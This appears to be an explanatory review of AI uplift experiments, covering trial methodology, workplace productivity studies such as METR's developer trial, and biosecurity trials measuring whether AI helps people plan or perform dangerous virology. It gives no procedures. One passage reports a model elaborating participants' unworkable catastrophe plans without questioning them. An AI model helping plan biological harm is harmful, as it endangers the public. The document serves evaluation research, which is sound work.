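# Generalizing from AI uplift experiments to real-world capability and risk

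## What does an uplift trial measure, and who relies on it?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI system or a different set of tools, give both groups the same kind of task and compare the results. Uplift is the change in performance that access to the AI system causes. Economists run these trials to measure how AI affects output per hour. AI developers and government bodies use them to judge whether a model could help someone with little training build a weapon. The design comes from medicine, where the randomized controlled trial (RCT) is the standard way to test whether a drug works.

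Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. RAND, a US research institute, uses the word for any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to the harm that bad actors might do with AI. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another. RAND's definition fits the experiments best, but it should also include decreases in performance. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial at a large US university in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move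 a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

### Two outcomes, one observed

Suppose four people each have to write the same report. Each person has two possible completion times in minutes, one without AI and one with it.

| Person | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| B | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| C | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| D | 80 | 55 | −25 |
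| Mean | 70 | 50 | −20 |

Researchers can never fill in this whole table. Someone who has written the report with AI cannot then write it for the first time without AI, so one figure in each row is always unknown, and so is the effect on that person. Statisticians call the two figures potential outcomes and the difference between them the treatment effect. A trial can only estimate the average treatment effect, the number in the bottom right-hand corner.

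A randomized trial decides who gets AI by drawing lots. Suppose the draw gives AI to A and D. They take 40 and 55 minutes, a mean of 47.5, while B and C take 90 and 50 minutes without it, a mean of 70. The researcher reports a saving of 22.5 minutes, when the true average saving is 20. Other draws miss by more. With A and C on AI the estimate is 37.5 minutes, and with B and D it is 2.5. But the estimates from all six possible draws of two people from four average exactly 20. Random assignment therefore gives an estimate that is right on average, with an error that tends to shrink as the groups grow. This isn't guaranteed when people choose for themselves. B and D gain most from AI and would probably have picked it, in which case every repetition of the comparison would have shown a saving of 2.5 minutes.

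The average also hides C, whom AI slows down. Four people who each save 20 minutes would produce the same headline.

The table also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call non-interference. Suppose A gets a good outline from the AI system and shows it to B. Then B's time "without AI" is 90 minutes if A is not assigned AI but perhaps 70 if A is, so there is no single number to put in the cell. An effect of the treatment on people who did not receive it is called a spillover. A spillover that helps the comparison group makes AI look less useful than it is, while one that harms the group does the reverse. For example, if freelancers with AI win contracts from freelancers without it, the gap between the groups widens even though the total amount of work has stayed the same.

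### Points, ratios and hours

Researchers can state one trial result in several ways, and these can give different impressions of how much AI helped. In a hypothetical trial, 50 people in each group have eight hours to complete a laboratory procedure. Ten finish without AI and 20 finish with it. The success rate is 20% without AI and 40% with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, is 2. If those able to finish unaided take six hours alone and four with AI, while the ten extra finishers need all eight, the average time among finishers is six hours in both groups, even though AI helped every finisher who had it. "Up 20 points", "doubled" and "no time saved" are therefore all correct descriptions of this trial.

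Ratios are most misleading when few people succeed. If one person in 50 succeeds without AI and three in 50 do with it, the ratio is 3, but one more success in the control group would cut it to 1.5. Ratios are also capped when success is common. If half the control group succeeds, no AI system can produce a ratio above 2. Percentage points can make an important increase look negligible when success is rare. A rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand is less than half a percentage point, but if ten thousand people make the attempt, it means 50 successes instead of ten.

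A time saving applies only to the task that was timed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in an analysis of its own staff's coding sessions. A researcher spends four hours coding with an AI agent and four hours in meetings. If the agent makes the coding four times as fast, the researcher does 2.5 days' worth of pre-AI work in one day, because the meetings take as long as before. Even that figure is too high if some of the extra code is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

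### Compared with what?

Uplift is always relative to what the control group may use. If 10% of novices complete a task with textbooks, 25% with a search engine and 30% with an AI system, the AI's uplift is 20 percentage points over textbooks and 5 over search. Neither figure is more correct as a measure of the model's uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and who described control groups with access to basic internet search, other software, or human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so even a group working "without AI" has some tools.

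The baseline that an uplift trial measures against keeps changing as people take up AI on their own. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that works on poorer countries' development, raises this problem in its 2026 note *AI RCTs Are Booming*. A trial may end up comparing the AI that researchers provide with the AI that participants were already using.

An uplift trial is contaminated when members of the control group use AI that the rules forbid. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a patient who does not get the trial drug probably cannot obtain it elsewhere, whereas anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot. Contamination can reduce the measured uplift. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and three in ten of the control group secretly use it with the same benefit, that group's success rate becomes 26% and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage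 points to 14.

### Three ways to be wrong

A trial has internal validity if it correctly measures the effect on those who took part. Contamination, spillovers and participants' hopes for the result can all threaten it. In the small experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers with and without an AI agent, and did better with the agent. All five were co-authors of the study, and they knew when they had the agent. They may have worked harder in the condition they expected to produce better results, and the data can't separate that effort from the agent's contribution.

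External validity concerns whether an effect holds for other people, places, times or versions of the treatment. In 2025, the organisation Active Site ran a trial to test whether AI chatbots helped novices with hands-on laboratory biology. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models do better. Even if the trial measured the effect of the 2025 models accurately, it could be a poor guide to the effect of later models.

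Construct validity is the degree to which a trial's task and measure represent what one wants to know about. A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews, gave about a thousand high-school mathematics students either a GPT-4 tutor or no AI. Students with the tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Practice scores are a sound measure of what students can do with AI, but here they were badly misleading about what students had learned. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127% and left no detectable deficit on the exam.

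### Who uses the results

Some users want to forecast productivity, so they multiply AI's effect on single tasks by the share of work that those tasks make up. For example, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the chatbot Claude cuts the time for a task by 80% and that people use it regularly for about 11% of work by wages, and therefore that it raises productivity by about 17%. METR (2026) examines this example in a note on how people switch between tasks. The 80% came from AI estimates of how long the tasks would take, not from a trial. Trials are the obvious way to check such an input, because people judge their own speed badly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. In an earlier METR trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

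Researchers also use these numbers to estimate how quickly AI research is accelerating. In February, METR (2026) reported on its trials with software developers and called AI's effect on their productivity an important input to that question. Converting productivity into research speed takes several steps. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the simplest model, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and estimates that a researcher's output is now 2.8 times as high. Because research also needs computing power, Kwa estimates that research and development runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

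Developers also write uplift into their safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A trial whose control group has a current search engine, with AI-written answers at the top of the page, therefore measures a smaller difference than the one the rule describes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold for systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree,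 to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For weapons of a new kind, the policy suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Neither company attaches a number to "meaningful" or "significantly", so someone has to decide how many percentage points, or what risk ratio, would count.

Both documents also have thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's "High" threshold is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and it notes in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily cause this.

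Governments have also adopted the method, mainly to study misuse. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews, seven at least partly concerned worst-case misuse by an attacker, and six dealt with biology. The median trial had 110 participants. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 because of security or commercial secrecy.

The number of trials is growing fast. CGD counted 10,214 entries since 2019 in two registries where economists announce their experiments, one run by the American Economic Association and the other for development studies. Of these, 739 involved AI. AI's share of entries was on course to reach about one in five in 2026, up from about one in thirty less than four years earlier. Many of the 739 are not uplift trials, because a mention of machine learning or facial recognition was enough to qualify. The count also probably misses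 some trials by companies that test models for weapons risk, since they have little reason to register with economists. In education, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 52 papers on AI's causal effects as of November, up from 20 in March. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large randomized trials, though not all of them will concern AI.

Suppose a developer has results from a sound trial that tested last spring's model with 110 students on one laboratory task and found a clear difference between the groups. The developer must now decide whether to release its next model. Development economists have argued for two decades over when a result from one setting applies in another, and here the result has to apply across five gaps between the trial and the release decision.

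- Other people: researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students stand in for them, just as volunteers stand in for a whole workforce in a trial of productivity.
- Other tasks: an attack, or a job, consists of many tasks, and the trial covered one of them.
- Other models: the next model will differ from the one in the trial, and its users will have had more practice with AI.
- Larger scale: millions of people will have access, including a few with rare skills or rare intentions whom a sample of 110 would almost certainly miss.
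- Everyone else's reactions: rivals adopt the same tools, employers change wages and hiring, and the people who guard against attacks adjust their defences.

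## What have trials of AI at work found?

Most studies of AI at work have found that it makes people faster or lets them finish more, with typical gains of 12% to 56%. But in one careful trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say with confidence which difference explains the conflicting results.

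### Studies from before 2025

The older studies tested AI tools that are now outdated. These tools suggested a reply, drafted a text or completed a few lines of code, and a person did the rest. The studies still matter because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, as METR noted in May 2026.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents at a business software company. Quartz reported that an AI tool suggested replies during chats, which the agents could use or ignore. The tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 14% on average. Novices improved by 34%, according to the literature review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. One likely reason novices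 gained more is that the tool passed on the habits of the best agents, who had less to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

The customer-support study compared agents who had the tool with agents who were still waiting for it, because the company introduced it in stages and did not randomize who got it first. Suppose the early group went from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved problems an hour while the waiting group went from 2.0 to 2.2. The researchers would subtract the second rise from the first and attribute the remaining 0.3 to the tool. That is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the tool. If managers gave it first to the teams that were already improving fastest, part of the 0.3 would have happened without it.

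*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at three companies. Each company randomly chose which of its software developers got early access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool for code. Microsoft's experiment began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, and Accenture's began in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave every team access in autumn 2023, but in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for review.

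Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after the company sent two reminders. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who took up Copilot because of the offer. For example, if half of a group takes it up and the whole group's output rises by 13%, the output of those who took it up must have risen by about 26%.

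Across the three companies, Copilot raised adopters' weekly pull requests by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Less experienced developers gained more. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Data from that experiment suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including them lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

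Cui and colleagues also used the same data to estimate the effect without the lottery, by comparing how developers' output changed when they adopted Copilot with how other developers' output changed over the same weeks. This gave 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% with the lottery, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. Chance could explain some of the disagreement, but the direction of the error isn't predictable, so readers can't correct non-randomized results just by lowering them. The customer-support study probably has less of this problem, because it relied on the company's timetable rather than each worker's decision to adopt.

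According to the teaching notes *Generative AI at work*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals online and found that AI saved a lot of time, mostly for the less skilled. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI raised productivity by 12% to 25% on 18 tasks that imitated a consultant's daily work. But consultants with AI did worse than those without it on a task that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier". The choice of task can therefore determine whether a trial finds a gain or a loss, even with the same people and model.

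### METR's trial of early 2025

Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that programmers with Copilot wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. The server had to pass tests the programmers could see. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues objected that such a task is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. They also distrusted counts of pull requests or lines of code, because AI can raise these without anyone getting more done. Their trial for METR used real tasks and measured how long they took.

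METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing a bug, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use a search engine. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections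 after another developer reviewed the code.

The trial randomized tasks instead of people, so each developer worked under both conditions and 16 people supplied 246 observations. The developers listed their tasks before the randomization, so nobody could make AI look good by splitting one task into three afterwards.

The researchers estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

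T is the time a task took. AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else that affects the time. The equation includes the forecast because, by chance, slightly harder tasks ended up in the AI group. Comparing raw averages gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for difficulty reduces it to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

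A task that takes an hour without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with it. The developers' forecasts before the work began implied 46 minutes, and their estimates after the study implied 48. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and each group's average prediction implied about 37 minutes. The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

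### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear on the other ten.

Four of the five factors concern how well the AI suited the work. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large, and developers complained that the AI made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working. Finally, it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and, in the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

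The remaining explanation is over-optimism, and the result is hard to understand without it. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped with little loss. If AI slowed developers down, they must have either misjudged its effect on their speed or liked it for other reasons. Some evidence supports the second possibility too, as 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, and some said the work took less effort.

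The researchers could largely rule out several flaws in the experiment. Developers used AI in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where the rules forbade it. The slowdown was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% when measured from self-reported times on the same tasks. Developers who completed everything they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI.

The evidence is less clear on whether the developers just needed more practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours of using it. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including this person's tasks lowers the estimated speed-up among experienced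 users to roughly zero.

Developers may also have done more work on each task when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on those tasks, although this difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better.

With 16 people, any comparison between subgroups is weak, and the researchers call this analysis speculative. The main result is stronger, but its confidence interval starts at only 2%. The researchers also warn against concluding from it that AI slows down most developers. METR's follow-up in late 2025 pointed towards a speed-up, though developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted the result.

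### Trials with AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files, running a program and correcting the errors. Cursor had an agent in early 2025, but agents have improved greatly since then, and workplace trials of newer ones are only beginning to appear. For instance, *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026) registers an experiment, running until July 2027, in which employees of a large consulting firm build and train their own AI agents.

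The most recent result comes from METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which makes it easier to recruit people who now depend on it. But it measures the uplift of one model over another. If Opus 4.6 also speeds people up, the uplift over working without AI is larger than 1.8 times, but the pilot can't show how much larger.

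Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker, and their text was of higher quality. The agent didn't count as a worker, so if each team had two members, a person with an agent made 1.5 ads for every two that a pair of people made. The agent was therefore a less productive partner than a human.

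| Study | Workers | Task | AI tool | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer-support agents | Their normal chats with customers | Suggested replies | First reported 2023 | 14% more problems resolved per hour |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consultants | 18 imitation consulting tasks | Chatbot | First reported 2023 | 12–25% higher productivity |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers at three companies | Their normal work | Copilot autocomplete | 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests per week |
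| Becker and colleagues | Experienced open-source developers | Their own tasks, listed in advance | Mainly Cursor with Claude | February–June 2025 | 19% more time per task |
| Ju and Aral | Online participants | Making advertisements | AI agent as teammate | First reported 2025 | 50% more ads per worker than in all-human teams |
| METR pilot | Volunteers for a research task | Speeding up a training script | Fable 5 | Reported November 2026 | 1.8 times as fast as with Opus 4.6 |

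### What people report and what trials measure

The 40-point gap between reported and measured speed in METR's 2025 trial is based on 16 developers and one generation of AI tools. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both reported and measured figures for the same people and the same outcome.

Surveys generally give higher figures than experiments. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated that in March 2025, AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been otherwise. At about that time, METR's trial measured a slowdown among other developers. But most surveys are more recent than most experiments, so better tools may explain some of the difference.

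Other evidence in the survey suggests that respondents exaggerated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

People may also interpret a question differently from the researcher. "How much faster are you with AI?" could refer to the tasks they would have done anyway, or to the tasks they do only because AI has made them quick.

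### Time, tasks and value

Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on one data analysis. With AI, the analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build two interactive charts that would have taken 25 hours each by hand. The original task takes 25% less time, and the number of completed tasks has tripled. The week's output would have taken 90 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report working 2.25 times as fast. But if the two charts together are worth only as much to the project as four hours of analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by 10%.

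METR's survey results fit this pattern. The median answers to its three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x, well below the threefold gain in speed.

Trials usually measure time or count tasks, because value is much harder to observe. Ju and Aral came closer than most to measuring value by running their ads on the social network X, where users saw them about five million times. Cui and colleagues used reviewers' decisions as a rough check on quality. With Copilot, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% at Microsoft, but the success rate of attempts to build a working program fell by 17% at Accenture.

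Later data give more reason to doubt that output counts reflect value. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review times, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Chen and Stratton (2026) likewise found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that only part of the gains in coding carries through to a firm's output.

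Counting a worker's output is even harder when an AI agent does some of the work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba, in which an AI agent handled some chats while the worker supervised. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, with or without the agent. In such a system, the number of chats per worker partly measures how many conversations one person can watch at once.

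Researchers haven't settled on a common measure of productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different indicators in studies of AI coding assistants, and a single study typically used five.

### Why do the results point in opposite directions?

The sharpest conflict is between the Copilot experiments, where developers with AI completed 26% more pull requests, and METR's trial, where they took 19% longer per task. Better models alone can't explain the difference, because METR's developers had the newer and stronger ones. The way people used the tools might explain it. A developer can ignore an autocomplete suggestion in a moment, but one who gives a whole task to an unreliable agent has to write instructions, wait and then check the result.

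Familiarity with the work could also explain why the results differ. Novices gained most in customer support, newer developers gained most at Microsoft, and METR's developers lost most on the tasks they knew best. But the developers in the Copilot experiments were also professionals doing their normal jobs, and Becker and colleagues class them as experienced and familiar with their code. Differences in familiarity among developers who already know their code well would have to matter a great deal to turn a gain into a loss.

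The two results could also be compatible. Suppose a developer completes ten tasks in a 40-hour week and submits one pull request for each. With AI, each task takes 19% longer, but the developer splits the work into smaller pieces and averages 1.5 pull requests per task. The developer now completes 8.4 tasks a week and submits 12.6 pull requests. METR would record a 19% slowdown, and Cui and colleagues would record a 26% increase in output. Cui and colleagues reasonably argue that an organization's norms keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, but they don't show that it stayed the same when developers adopted Copilot.

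The existing studies don't show which of these explanations is right because they differ in too many ways at once. METR's trial differs from the Copilot experiments in its tool, outcome measure, workers, and projects, and in whether it randomly assigned tasks or people. Only one of the main studies found a slowdown, so anything unusual about that study could explain the result. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to give veterans and newcomers on one project the same tool and tasks. To isolate the effect of the outcome measure, they would have to record both time per task and pull requests for the same developers, under an assignment that lasted long enough for work habits to change.

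## What have trials of AI help with dangerous biology found?

AI has brought large gains on written biology tasks, but only small or uncertain gains in laboratory work. In the largest published laboratory trial, about one in 17 novices completed the main sequence of tasks, and those with AI did no better than those without it. Biologists with PhDs have written better plans with newer models, though expert graders still found serious errors in the plans. These trials cover only parts of what an attacker would have to do, since participants wrote plans, answered test questions or worked with harmless materials.

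### Written plans

In an early trial for RAND in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared attack plans that 36 people of mixed experience wrote with or without a chatbot. The average score was slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other, but both differences could be due to chance. OpenAI tested 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students the same year. With GPT-4, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher among the PhDs and 0.25 points higher among the students. Both differences could again be due to chance. Current models are far more capable than the ones in these trials.

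Anthropic has since run planning trials on several of its models. In the 2025 trials, Claude Opus 4 gave notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons, and this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. In the first, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult published virology procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten also had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders scored each plan out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

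Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet-only group's plans. But Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8. The best plan had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four, so none of the plans would have worked. Cutting critical failures from seven to four is a large improvement, but the plan still fails, so a rising score can't show how close anyone is to a workable plan.

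The comparison between models is less certain than the comparison with the internet. An earlier group that used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, and with ten people in each group the difference could also be chance. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans by itself as an agent. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

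In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. All ten had the model, so the trial couldn't measure uplift directly. Instead, outside experts judged how much the model had contributed. They didn't rate any plan as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. In some cases the model had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

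Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, this time with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

A related exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease gave a more worrying result. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, and Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no pair worked without AI, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would otherwise have won. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the exercise didn't measure this. Anthropic concluded that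 Mythos 5 could not yet replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who could program and had backgrounds in science or engineering, typically did one longer task each. With AI, participants could consult several leading models of mid-2025. Without it, they could search the internet but had to avoid AI-written answers.

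Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is a success rate of about 18%, close to the observed rate. Both rates are low partly because many questions had several correct options, and participants had to identify all of them.

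On most of the question sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology set, for example, the model scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI. Novices often failed to get a right answer that the models could have given, or got it and chose their own answer instead. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Novices with AI clearly beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 28% to its 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted online. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from those questions.

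Novices with AI also outscored human experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, they scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The comparison shows that novices with AI and ample time can match hurried experts on written questions, but not that they have acquired the experts' skill.

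Novices did no better with AI on one long virology task, scoring 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the method. This suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, and that the uplift disappears when the control group already has that information.

The ten people who answered the written questions also alternated between working with and without AI, in a fixed rather than random order. Alternating controls for differences in ability, since each person worked both ways. Participants knew when they had AI and may have tried harder then, but that is unlikely to account for a gain this large.

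A second study, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar effect on written work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. That ratio alone doesn't show how many of them succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that AI-written protocols have proved feasible in a real laboratory. This is stronger evidence of the instructions' quality than a grader's opinion, but a novice would still have to carry them out.

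### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of 153 participants near Boston, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks in summer 2025, a total of 156 hours.

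Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The first task tested basic measuring skill. The next three were the core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These three represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task tested a measurement technique.

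The AI group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The control group could read or watch almost anything online, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Only four members of the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally.

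Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI either greatly helping or greatly hindering people.

Far more people succeeded at the first core task, growing cells. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance 2.5% of the time. But excluding people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks, which makes it less surprising that one of them produced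 a result like this.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. The pooled estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability of being above 1, which would mean that AI helps at least a little. For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

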